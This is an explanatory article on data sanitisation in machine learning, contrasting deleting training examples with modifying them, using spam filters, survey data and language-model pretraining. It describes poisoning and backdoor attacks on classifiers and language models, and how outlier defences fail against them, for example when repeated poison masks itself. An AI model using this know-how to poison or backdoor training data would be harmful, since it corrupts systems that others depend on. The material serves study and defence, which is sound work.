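# Data sanitisation in machine learning: removing outliers versus modifying individual examples

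## Two meanings of "data sanitisation"

In machine learning, data sanitisation means cleaning training data to protect a model or the people whose information the data contain. Researchers use the term for both deletion, which removes whole examples and leaves the others unchanged, and modification, which keeps an example but changes its input, its label or part of its text. When a company announces that it has sanitised its training data, a reader cannot tell whether it removed some examples or kept them all and masked the names. Deletion and modification also guard against different dangers.

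### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It learns from examples, each consisting of an email (the input) and a label, either "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). For a language model, which learns from running text, an example is a single document. The filter turns each email into a list of numbers $x$, such as how often each word occurs, and each label into a number $y$, say +1 for spam and −1 for ham. A simple linear filter has a list of weights $\theta$, one per word. It multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds up the results, and classifies the email as spam if the total $\theta^\top x$ is positive.

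Training means finding good weights. For that the engineer needs a loss function, which measures how badly the filter does on one example. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, mainly use the hinge loss, $\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\, 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$. A spam email with a total of 1 or more costs nothing. One with a total of 0.4 costs 0.6, and one with a total of −1, which the filter would let through as ham, costs 2. Training picks the weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights:

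$$\hat\theta = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The engineer then tries the filter on a separate set of labelled emails. The test error is the fraction of those $m$ emails that the filter $f_{\hat\theta}$ puts in the wrong class:

$$\text{test error} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{I}\,[\,f_{\hat\theta}(x_j) \neq y_j\,]$$

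where $\mathbf{I}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

Every training example contributes to the average loss, and the hinge loss has no upper bound, so a few examples far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can change the weights used for everybody. It therefore matters where the examples come from. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which an organisation trains one filter on the mail that all its staff receive, and retrains it every week or so because spam keeps changing. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore add an example to its training set.

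### Poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy attacks

Poisoning is tampering with training data in order to change what the model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Spam filters followed in 2008, with the work of Nelson and colleagues. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by sending it spam that contained an entire English dictionary. SpamBayes does not minimise a loss. It gives each word $w$ a spam score from simple counts:

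$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of ham emails that do. Suppose a word occurs in 20 of 5,000 ham emails and in 1 of 5,000 spam emails. Its score is about 0.05, which counts strongly in favour of ham. Adding 101 dictionary emails, all correctly labelled as spam, means the word occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam emails, which raises its score to about 0.83. The scores of all the other uncommon words in the dictionary rise too, so ordinary mail begins to look like spam.

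Nelson and colleagues worked at roughly that scale. They added 101 attack emails to 10,000 others, about 1% of the set, and the filter's accuracy fell so far that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. They acknowledge that the percentage understates the amount of text added a little, because the attack emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many words as the whole original data set. Still, a filter's owner is more likely to count messages than words. This attack is an example of general degradation, which makes the model worse across the board. NIST calls it availability poisoning.

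Targeted poisoning aims to change how a model classifies a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam full of the rivals' names and products, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In their experiments, with 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If an attacker could get emails containing an odd phrase into the training set with the label "ham", spam containing that phrase might later pass, while the filter went on working normally for all other mail. This attack requires control over labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the inputs but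 not their labels, as in the dictionary attack, where the attacker's emails really are spam.

Language models have the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on data sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The attack took a near-constant number of documents whatever the size of the data set, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data. The largest data set was more than forty times the size of the smallest, so its poisoned share was smaller by about that factor, which presumably makes the poisoned documents no easier to find.

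An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, after training, so that the model misclassifies it. A familiar example is a spam email in which the spammer has swapped a few words to get past a filter. The training data may be clean, and the filter doesn't change. Nelson and colleagues contrast these older attacks, which modify the spam, with their own, which modify the filter. Researchers usually compute the alteration mathematically, but real attackers can use cruder methods. NIST describes an investigation of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

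Privacy attacks instead use the model to learn about its training data. The attacker doesn't have to alter anything, and often only needs to send the model queries and read the answers. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given example was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the example. If a model was trained only on the records of patients with one disease, showing that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. In training data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce pieces of its training text. Both attacks are a concern for an organisation that trains a model on everyone's mail.

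### The footnote of 2018

In *Less is More*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) tried to make image classifiers harder to fool with adversarial examples. They removed outliers, meaning examples that some score marks as unusual, from sets of digit images and trained again on the remaining images. They call this removal "sanitization" and the resulting networks "sanitized models". In a footnote, they distinguish their method from data sanitisation, which they say "commonly modifies individual datum", whereas "we modify no example but merely remove outliers".

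The footnote is right about one large body of research. In 1999 a group of database researchers took up a confidentiality problem. Companies and agencies wanted to share databases, but data mining could uncover rules that the owners would rather keep secret. *Disclosure Limitation of Sensitive Rules* (Atallah, Bertino and colleagues, 2000), the report version of that work, gives the example of a rule that 90% of air-force bases with a certain secret plane also have helicopters of a certain type. A rule's support is the share of records that contain all the items in it, and mining programs report only rules whose support exceeds a minimum. Atallah and colleagues used "sanitization" to mean changing the database so that the support of the sensitive rules drops below the minimum while as many other rules as possible can still be mined.

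Atallah and colleagues considered two versions of the task. In the first, the owner removes whole records. In the second, which works "at a finer granularity", the owner removes single items from a record and keeps the rest. They proved that finding the best solution is NP-hard in both versions, so no known method is fast in every case, and they made the second version their main subject. Later work followed them. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge By Data Sanitization* (2003), Oliveira and Zaïane credited the idea to Atallah and colleagues, called the procedure "data sanitization", and remarked that it "slightly modifies some data". Their algorithm removes a chosen "victim item" from each record that supports a secret rule. On an artificial database of 100,000 records, hiding every secret rule removed 3.55% of the data and accidentally hid 18.3% of the harmless rules. *Dare to share* (2007)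 also uses "data sanitization" to mean modifying the sensitive records.

The secrets in these papers belonged to companies and armed forces, but other researchers applied the word to personal records. Bishop, Bhumiratana and colleagues (2004), in *How to Sanitize Data?*, treated sanitising as a compromise between an analyst who needs the data and a provider who needs privacy. Bishop, Cummins and colleagues (2010), in *Relationships and Data Sanitization*, defined it as transforming data so that an adversary cannot determine the sensitive parts, and divided the methods into generalisation and perturbation. Generalisation replaces a value with a range that includes it, as when a birth date becomes a birth year. Perturbation replaces a value with an incorrect one while ensuring that the analysis still gives the right result, for instance by adding a random amount to each salary. They use deletion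 to mean removing one value from within a record, and they count it as extreme generalisation because the missing value could be anything.

Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) still use the term this way in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, where they describe text sanitisation as rewriting parts of a document to prevent the disclosure of personal information. They contrast it with redaction, which blacks out the revealing words instead of replacing them with broader terms that let a reader still follow the text. Liu and colleagues may have picked up the privacy sense at the University of California, Davis, where Bishop also worked, but this is a guess, since the footnote cites nobody.

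### The other usage

Researchers who study poisoning have used the phrase to mean nearly the opposite since about the time they adopted it. In 2007 a group at Columbia University was working on anomaly detectors for computer networks, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic includes an attack, the detector learns that the attack is normal and misses it next time. In *Data Sanitization*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues already wrote that such an attack would "poison" the model. They added a "sanitization phase" before the final training, in which a vote among many small models decides which packets to throw out and the rest are left unedited. The stated goal was to "remove both attacks and non-regular traffic from the training data".

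A year later, the same group published a fuller version, *Casting out Demons* (2008), which later authors tend to cite. In it, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues also note that an organisation that releases its real network traffic may reveal sensitive information, but they set this privacy problem aside and focus on keeping the data "pristine". For them, sanitising means removing attacks and rubbish from the data, not protecting sensitive information. Koh and colleagues cite the 2008 paper when they define data sanitisation as filtering out anomalous training examples before training the model, and NIST now uses "training data sanitization" for the removal of poisoned examples.

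Even within computer security, the word had more than one meaning in those years. Also in 2007, Killourhy and Maxion, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied data on insider threats, people who abuse legitimate access to a system. Organisations sanitise such data to protect confidentiality before sharing it, and Killourhy and Maxion asked whether the changes leave artefacts that distort later experiments. Sanitising here must mean altering the contents of the data. Outside machine learning, the word has a third sense in NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, where it means making the data on a disk or other storage medium infeasible to recover.

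The footnote describes privacy research fairly but omits the literature closest to its own subject. It is hard to say whether modification is the more common meaning overall, since none of these papers gives a count. Liu and colleagues scored their training examples, dropped the strange ones and trained on the rest, which is the operation that Cretu and colleagues and Koh and colleagues call data sanitisation. Koh and colleagues, however, assume that an attacker has slipped examples into the training set, whereas Liu and colleagues state that their training set contains only normal examples, some of them hard to read, and that the attacker comes later with altered inputs. The same operation can therefore be used against two different threats, but it is not guaranteed to work equally well against both.

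Modification can also serve different purposes. A privacy researcher may use it to hide a name, while a security researcher might use it to correct a label that an attacker has flipped. Because the term "data sanitisation" does not specify the operation or the adversary, one has to ask separately what deletion and modification each assume about the data and what each protects.

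## Deleting an example and changing an example

Let $D$ be the training set and $z = (x, y)$ one example in it, an input with its label. To delete, a defender chooses a feasible set $F$, the region of possible examples that the defence accepts, and trains only on the examples inside it:

$$D' = D \cap F$$

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) defines data sanitisation as keeping only the examples in a data set $D$ that belong to a set $F$ of acceptable examples. $D$ contains both clean and poisoned examples, and the defender has to choose $F$ without knowing which are which. $F$ contains pairs of inputs and labels, so an email about cheap pills might be acceptable with the label "spam" but not with the label "ham". Sanitisation removes the examples outside $F$, leaves the rest unchanged and adds no new ones.

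To modify, the defender keeps every example and applies a function $T$ to it:

$$D' = \{\,T(z) : z \in D\,\}$$

$T(z)$ is $z$ for most examples, and for the rest it is a version of $z$ with a different input, a different label or altered text. If two examples become identical, $D'$ keeps both copies, so it has as many examples as $D$.

Engineers who prepare text for language models usually both delete and change examples, one after the other. *Data-Juicer* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source system that keeps the two operations separate in its code. A "filter" returns true or false depending on whether a text should stay, and a "mapper" returns an edited text. A developer can check a filter by looking at the texts it discarded, and a mapper by comparing texts before and after the edit. According to *Data-Juicer 2.0* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), mappers and filters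 make up about 90% of the operators in the later version. Mappers don't match $T$ exactly, since some turn one text into several and so change the number of texts.

### Two senses of "per-example"

Liu and colleagues distinguished modifying individual examples from removing outliers. The two are easy to confuse because people can call a cleaning step "per-example" either when the defender alters the contents of one example (a per-example change) or when the defender needs to look at only that example to know what to do with it (a per-example decision).

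Deletion never edits an example, but the decision to delete one can depend on that example alone. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, removed every document that contained any word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces the list to a search engine, which used it to keep offensive words out of autocompletions. The list includes the word "sex", so a single occurrence was enough to remove a health leaflet, with no need to compare it with other documents.

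Steinhardt and colleagues make a related distinction between fixed defences, whose feasible set $F$ doesn't depend on the poisoned data, and data-dependent ones. Their example of a fixed defence is a rule that accepts only documents containing only licensed words. An attacker can try to write poison that satisfies such a rule but can't change the rule. If the defender computes $F$ from the training set, the attacker can move its boundary by adding examples.

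Outlier removal is usually a data-dependent defence, because an example is unusual only in comparison with something. An exception is one of Liu and colleagues' two methods, which scores handwritten digits with a model trained on computer fonts, so an image's score doesn't depend on the other handwritten images. The fonts provide an outside standard, as the blocklist does for C4.

Modifying an example, like deleting one, may or may not require looking at the rest of the dataset. An engineer can blur the faces in a photograph without seeing any other photograph. Oliveira and Zaïane modified individual records by removing single items, but they had to count a secret rule's support across the database to know whether the rule was still visible.

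| | The example alone is enough to decide | The decision needs other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Drop every document that contains a banned word | Drop the emails farthest from the average of their class |
| Modification | Blur the faces in a photograph | Lower an extreme value to the next highest one |

### One odd value in ten

Suppose a survey asks ten people how many kilometres they travel to work, and the answers are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 62. The mean is 10, which is farther than nine of the ten people travel. Deleting the 62 gives a mean of 38/9, or 4.22. Clipping it to 6, the next highest answer, gives 44/10, or 4.40. If the analyst decides that the person meant 6.2 and corrects the answer, the mean is 4.42.

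These three repairs give similar results, all far from 10. The best one depends on where the 62 came from. Somebody may have invented it, in which case there are only nine real commuters and their mean is 4.22. It may be 6.2 with a misplaced decimal point. Or one person may really travel 62 kilometres.

| Treatment | Mean | Error if 62 was invented | Error if it was 6.2 | Error if it was genuine |
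|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 62 | 10.00 | +5.78 | +5.58 | 0 |
| Delete it | 4.22 | 0 | −0.20 | −5.78 |
| Clip it to 6 | 4.40 | +0.18 | −0.02 | −5.60 |
| Correct it to 6.2 | 4.42 | +0.20 | 0 | −5.58 |

The exact repair is to delete the 62 if it was invented and to correct it if its decimal point slipped. Clipping is never exact, but it is close in both cases. Correcting an invented answer is arguably worse than the error of 0.20 suggests, because it turns a conspicuous fake into a plausible one that nobody will question later. All three repairs do serious damage if the 62 was genuine.

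ASTM, a standards body for materials testing, gives much the same advice in its *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations* (2021). Experimenters who know that a measurement went wrong should discard it without any statistical test, whether or not it agrees with the rest. If they can reliably correct the value, they may sometimes keep the corrected version. If the value is merely an extreme case of ordinary variation, they should treat it like the others.

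A statistical test can't show whether the respondent lied, mistyped or lives in the next county. The standard's basic test subtracts the mean from the suspect value and divides by the standard deviation, which here gives $(62 - 10)/18.3 = 2.84$. For ten observations from a normal distribution, a result above 2.41 should occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the 62 is clearly an outlier under that assumption. Commuting distances are probably not normally distributed, however, which makes the result less certain.

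### Trimming and winsorising

Statisticians were arguing over whether to delete or change suspect observations long before the first spam filters. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), John Tukey starts from the surveyor's distinction between "errors", which one has to live with, and "blunders", whose effects one has to avoid. For a long time the standard response to a suspected blunder was to reject the observation. Tukey warns that nobody can be sure which values are the "wild shots" from one body of data alone.

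Trimming is the systematic form of rejection. The analyst removes the $k$ lowest and the $k$ highest values and treats the remainder as if it were the whole sample. Winsorising takes its name from Charles Winsor, whom Tukey met in 1941. Winsor did not throw outliers away but changed each one to the nearest value that he did not seriously suspect. With the values in ascending order, $y_{(1)}$ to $y_{(n)}$, SAS's *Trimmed and Winsorized Means*, a page from the manual of a statistics package, gives formulas equivalent to these:

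$$\bar y_{\text{trimmed}} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} y_{(i)}$$

$$\bar y_{\text{winsorised}} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\,\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} y_{(i)} + k\left(y_{(k+1)} + y_{(n-k)}\right)\right]$$

Trimming deletes values, so the divisor falls to $n - 2k$, whereas Winsorising modifies them and keeps the divisor at $n$. With $k = 1$, trimming the commuting data removes the 2 and the 62 and leaves eight values with a mean of 4.5. Winsorising changes the 2 to 3 and the 62 to 6, and the mean of the ten values is also 4.5 because the middle values happen to be symmetrical. The clipping in the earlier table is a one-sided version of Winsorising. NIST's *Windsorized Mean Plot* (1997) allows this by letting the analyst choose separate percentages for the two ends.

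Winsor's reason for keeping the outlier in some form was that the size of an apparently wild value is untrustworthy, but whether it is high or low still deserves attention. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) quotes Tukey's summary of this principle. In the survey, applying it means accepting that the respondent lives farther out than most but ignoring how far. This is sensible if the true answer was 6.2, which would still be the longest commute. If somebody invented the answer, neither its size nor its direction is useful.

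Both methods make the estimated mean less precise when nothing is wrong with the data. Tukey gives figures for samples of 11 from a normal distribution, with two values trimmed or winsorised at each end. The variance of the plain mean, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is 0.091. Winsorising raises the variance to 0.095 and trimming, which deletes the values, raises it to 0.102, increases of about 4% and 12%. For samples from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values very often, the variance of the plain mean is infinite while the other two are finite, and Tukey presumes that trimming does better than winsorising.

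The analogy with training data is limited. A commute is one number, so the meaning of "the nearest value" is clear. An email is a list of thousands of numbers with a label, and a defender can clip each number and still miss a problem with the email as a whole. For example, capping word counts would not have stopped the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because SpamBayes registers only whether an email contains a word.

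### Borderline cases

Relabelling an example is modification, since $T$ turns $(x, y)$ into $(x, y')$ and leaves the input unchanged. It is a stronger intervention than deletion. If an attacker has marked a spam email as ham, deleting the email removes false evidence, while relabelling it also adds true evidence. The risk is larger too, because wrongly relabelling a good example adds an error to the data, whereas wrongly deleting it only loses the example. This is true whether the new label comes from, say, a human check or the labels of similar emails.

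Giving an example zero weight is harder to place. The defender leaves the data set alone and changes the training objective, multiplying the loss on each example by an importance weight $w_i$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

If $w_i = 0$, example $i$ adds nothing to the total for any $\theta$, and the filter comes out almost exactly as if the defender had deleted the example. The only difference is that the sum is still divided by $n$ instead of $n - 1$, which makes the penalty on large weights slightly stronger, by 0.01% for a set of 10,000 emails. Strictly speaking, this is robust training, which changes the learning procedure and not the data, but it has almost the same effect on this filter as deletion. Statisticians treat the two as interchangeable. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025), for example,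 recovers the trimmed mean from a general weighted formula by setting the weight to one below a cut-off and zero otherwise. The equivalence doesn't extend to privacy, because the example is still on the disk. A weight of one half fits neither the definition of deleting an example nor that of changing one.

Blanking all of an example's text while keeping its label is modification by the definition, because the number of examples stays the same. Whether it acts like deletion depends on the model. For the linear filter, a blank email is a list of zeros, so $\theta^\top x$ is 0 and the hinge loss is 1 for every $\theta$. A constant doesn't affect which $\theta$ is best, so blanking has the same effect as zero weight. In SpamBayes, however, a blank email still counts as an email. Before the dictionary attack, the uncommon word in the earlier example had a score of 0.048. If the defender blanks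 the 101 dictionary emails instead of deleting them, the word occurs in 1 of 5,101 spam emails and its score falls only to 0.047. With 5,000 blank emails it would be 0.024. In the commuting data, a blank has to become some number, and an analyst who enters 0 for the 62 gets a mean of 3.8, lower than the mean after any of the repairs.

Masking one word, which leaves the rest of the example in place, is the clearest case of modification, although Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, call it "removal" when they replace single tokens with a placeholder. They wanted language models that learn as little medicine as possible but still learn biology, as a harmless stand-in for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. They compared dropping whole documents with replacing only the medical tokens. When they replaced tokens, their largest model, with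 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. The fraction was about 1/30 when they dropped whole documents.

Another experiment left the medical tokens visible but ignored them in the loss. This gives zero weight to part of an example. Here, zero weight is not equivalent to deletion, because the model still reads the medical words as context for the words that follow.

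One reason to change an example rather than delete it is that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise useful documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English pages. An attacker can exploit this by adding poisoned comments to useful pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists 372,883 pages with a comment system in a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 84,429 of them accept comments from people without an account. A defender who can find a poisoned comment under a good article would do better to remove the comment than to delete the article.

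Replacing an example with a synthetic one is modification if the replacement depends on the original. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes how a language model rewrote unsafe web texts to explain the danger while keeping the useful facts, producing more than 100 billion tokens. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) adds a more drastic rewrite that turns the most harmful texts into a request and a polite refusal. Little of the original is left, but its subject still determines what the model is taught to refuse, so this is also a $T(z)$.

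If the replacement has nothing to do with the original, it makes more sense to call the change a deletion followed by an addition. If an analyst replaces the 62 with 4.22, the mean of the other nine answers, there are ten values again and their mean is 4.22, the same as after deletion, but the tenth value carries no information about the tenth person.

Removing duplicates is a form of deletion, since it removes whole examples and leaves the others unchanged. But it doesn't fit the formula $D \cap F$, because two identical emails are the same point, so any region $F$ accepts both or rejects both. The defender has to number the examples first so that the copies differ. A quality filter does fit the formula. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which each item gets a score of 0 or 1, and $F$ contains the items that score 1. Removing duplicates always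 requires comparing examples with each other, but it isn't outlier removal, because a text that occurs a thousand times is common. Engineers mostly remove duplicates to save storage and keep the data varied, so it counts as sanitisation only when the aim is protection.

### What each operation presupposes

Deletion works only if the defender can recognise the bad example and can do without it. Recognising it doesn't require knowing what it should have been, which helps when an attacker made it up. Doing without it is harder than it sounds, because the defender will also delete some good examples by mistake. To prove their guarantees, Steinhardt and colleagues have to assume that $F$ is not so small that it excludes important clean examples. How much harm a deletion does also depends on how the data will be used. Deleting the 62 lowers the standard deviation of the commuting data from 18.3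 to 1.4, so if the answer was genuine, a planner would wrongly conclude that everybody lives close to work. ASTM warns about this effect, and suggests setting some outliers aside for separate study because they may be the most interesting observations.

Modifying examples doesn't always require recognising the bad ones, since a defender can apply the same change to every example, as when an agency adds a random amount to every salary. Repairing a bad example, however, requires information about the correct version. Sometimes the example itself contains that information, as when a misplaced decimal point leaves the right digits in place. But a web page with a false statement may contain nothing that helps correct it, and a language model that rephrases the page in the style of an encyclopedia could easily preserve the falsehood.

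For the spam filter, a flipped label is a good candidate for modification because a person who reads the email can usually tell what the label should be. If the defender can find the dictionary emails, it makes sense to delete them, because their labels are already correct and there is no legitimate message to restore.

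## How outliers are found, and why an outlier need not be poison

To delete the dictionary emails, a defender first has to find them. Training sets are too large to read in full, so the defender scores each example and deletes those with the highest scores. Every score depends on what counts as normal, and definitions of normal vary widely.

### Voting by time slice

In their method for network traffic, Cretu and colleagues assume that any particular attack will appear in a few short bursts, because administrators eventually patch or disconnect the infected machines, while ordinary traffic continues throughout. They had about 500 hours of traffic from three hosts, and they cut the first 300 hours into slices and trained a small anomaly detector, called a micro-model, on each. Slices of three to five hours worked well, and three-hour slices give 100 micro-models.

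Each micro-model $M_i$ then labels every packet $P_j$ from the next 100 hours. The label $L_{j,i}$ is 1 if the packet looks abnormal to that model and 0 if it looks normal. The packet's score is the weighted share of votes for "abnormal":

$$\text{score}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_{j,i}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. The defender keeps the packets whose scores are at most a threshold $V$ and trains the final detector on them.

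The threshold limits how widespread an attack can be. Suppose an attack got into a share $N_p$ of the slices. The micro-models trained on those slices have learned it as normal and vote 0. If all the others vote 1 and the weights are equal, the attack packet scores $1 - N_p$, and the defender deletes it only if $1 - N_p > V$, which is the same as

$$1 - V > N_p$$

With $V = 0.35$, the method can remove an attack that appears in fewer than 65% of the slices. A lower threshold lets it remove attacks that appear in more slices, but it also deletes more legitimate packets that were absent from some micro-models' training data.

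Cretu and colleagues used the last 100 hours to test two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl. Anagram caught none of the attack packets on any of the three hosts when trained on the raw traffic and all of them when trained on the sanitised traffic, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.01–0.07% to 0.10–0.34%. Sanitising the training traffic raised the share of attack packets Payl caught on the three hosts from 0%, 40% and 64% to 77%, 61% and 87%. The paper reports a fivefold rise in the average detection rate. The baseline is probably a version of Anagram that used signatures of known attacks and caught 17–20% of the attack packets, because a fivefold rise can't start from plain Anagram's 0%.

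This method treats traffic as normal if it appears in most slices. It therefore removes rare but harmless material, such as the random strings in web cookies, along with the attacks. Cretu and colleagues wanted this material removed because it gives a detector no information about the site. The method is vulnerable to continuous attacks. When they put one attack packet into every slice, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. To counter this, they proposed that several sites exchange models of the traffic they have rejected, since an attacker would struggle to sustain the same attack on all of them at once.

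### Measuring the harm an email does

Nelson and colleagues ignored what an email looks like and measured what it does to the filter. They call their defence Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The defender draws 20 emails as a miniature training set $T_i$ and 50 as a validation set, then trains one filter on $T_i$ and another on $T_i$ plus the suspect email $q$. Let $c_i(T)$ be the number of emails in the $i$-th validation set that a filter trained on $T$ classifies correctly. After five draws, the email's impact is

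$$\text{impact}(q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\,c_i(T_i \cup \{q\}) - c_i(T_i)\,\big]$$

and the defender deletes $q$ if this number is strongly negative. The training sets are tiny, which helps, because one email among 20 can change a filter visibly while one among 10,000 usually can't.

In a small experiment, Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven variants of the dictionary attack. Each dictionary email reduced the number of ham emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in each validation set. No ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those two figures flags all the attack emails and none of the ordinary spam.

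RONI treats an example as normal if training on it does not worsen results on the emails the defender already has. It therefore failed against the contractor's attack on rival bids, which affects an email that has not arrived yet. Backdoors raise the same difficulty because the defender has no inputs containing the trigger on which to measure the harm, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They add that this kind of test requires retraining the model about once for each example, which is not feasible for a deep neural network.

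### Scores based on position

Most detectors need less computation than RONI because they compare an example's position with the positions of the others. Koh and colleagues describe five that follow the same procedure. The defender computes a summary of the whole training set, including any poison, and uses it to score each example. The defender then sets a threshold for each class that discards a chosen share of its examples, such as the highest-scoring 5%. The feasible set $F$ contains everything below the threshold. The defender discards the chosen share even when nobody has attacked.

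In the table below, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average inputs, or centroids, of the two classes, and $\mu_y$ is the centroid of the example's own class. The model $\hat\theta$ is trained on all the data, and the columns of $B$ are the main directions of the data, explained below.

| Rule | Score of an example $(x, y)$ | What it treats as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2$ | Being near the average of the class |
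| Slab | $\lvert (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y) \rvert$ | Being near that average in the one direction that separates the classes |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour | Having other examples close by |
| Training loss | $\ell(\hat\theta; x, y)$ | Agreeing with a model trained on everything |
| Singular-value decomposition | $\lVert (I - BB^\top)\,x \rVert_2$ | Being a mixture of patterns common in the data |

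The first two rules can rank the same emails in opposite orders. Suppose the filter counts only the words "pills" and "the". The average spam email contains them 3 and 10 times, and the average ham email 0 and 10 times. A long spam email with counts of 3 and 40 is 30 from the spam centroid, but its slab score is 0 because it is unusual only in its count of "the", which has the same average in spam and ham. An email labelled spam with counts of 0 and 10 is only 3 from the spam centroid, although its counts match the ham average exactly, and its slab score is $|3 \times (-3)| = 9$. The centroid rule would delete the long email first, while the slab rule would first delete the other email, which is probably mislabelled.

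Steinhardt and colleagues call the centroid rule the sphere defence. In practice the defence is data-dependent, because the defender must estimate the centroids, and every poisoned example pulls the estimate a little towards itself.

The nearest-neighbour rule makes no assumption about the shape of a class, so it can accept a class made up of several separate groups. Koh and colleagues set $k$ to 5. Both this rule and centroid distance have trouble with inputs that have many features. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) compares several distance-based detectors and finds that they all suffer from the "curse of dimensionality". When each example is represented by thousands of word counts, many small, irrelevant differences add up until similar and dissimilar examples are about equally far apart.

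The loss rule deletes the examples that the trained model fits worst, such as an email labelled ham that the filter classifies as spam with high confidence. Koh and colleagues compare this to the slab rule, except that the direction is learned in training. But the model has also been trained on the poisoned examples, and if it fits them well, their loss is low.

Singular-value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the data, and an example's score is the length of the part those directions leave unexplained. Suppose "meeting" and "agenda" nearly always occur equally often in emails, so that the main direction is $(1, 1)$. An email with counts of 30 and 30 lies exactly along this direction and scores 0, even though its counts are high. An email with counts of 3 and 0 is closest to the point $(1.5, 1.5)$ on that line, which leaves $(1.5, -1.5)$ unexplained and gives a score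 of 2.1. Koh and colleagues keep just enough directions to leave 5% of the data's total squared size unexplained.

### Outliers that hide each other

A summary computed from the whole data set includes the bad examples, and several of them together can make each other look normal. Statisticians call this masking. In the ten commuting distances, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 62, a rule that deletes everything more than two standard deviations from the mean catches the 62. Now suppose that 62 appears three times instead of once:

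| Copies of 62 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of 62 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 2.84 | Yes |
| 2 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 2.02 | Barely |
| 3 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 1.66 | No |

With three copies, the rule flags nothing. Making the false answers more extreme doesn't expose them either, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. Three copies of 62,000 would also score 1.66.

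The usual fix is to measure each answer's distance from the median and divide it by the median of those distances instead of the standard deviation. With three copies of 62, the median answer is 5 and the median distance from it is 1.5, so each 62 scores $57/1.5 = 38$, while the nine honest answers score 2 or less. This works as long as the false answers are in the minority. With ten copies of 62 and nine honest answers, the median would be 62, and the rule would delete the honest answers.

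Masking can be more extreme under the nearest-neighbour rule. With $k = 2$ and three copies of 62, each 62 has two neighbours at distance 0, while every honest answer has its second-nearest neighbour at distance 1, so the false answers look like the most normal values in the set. Raising $k$ to 3 exposes them, since the third neighbour of a 62 is a 6, but an attacker can hide them again with one more copy. The 101 dictionary emails all contain the same dictionary, so they would easily pass with $k = 5$.

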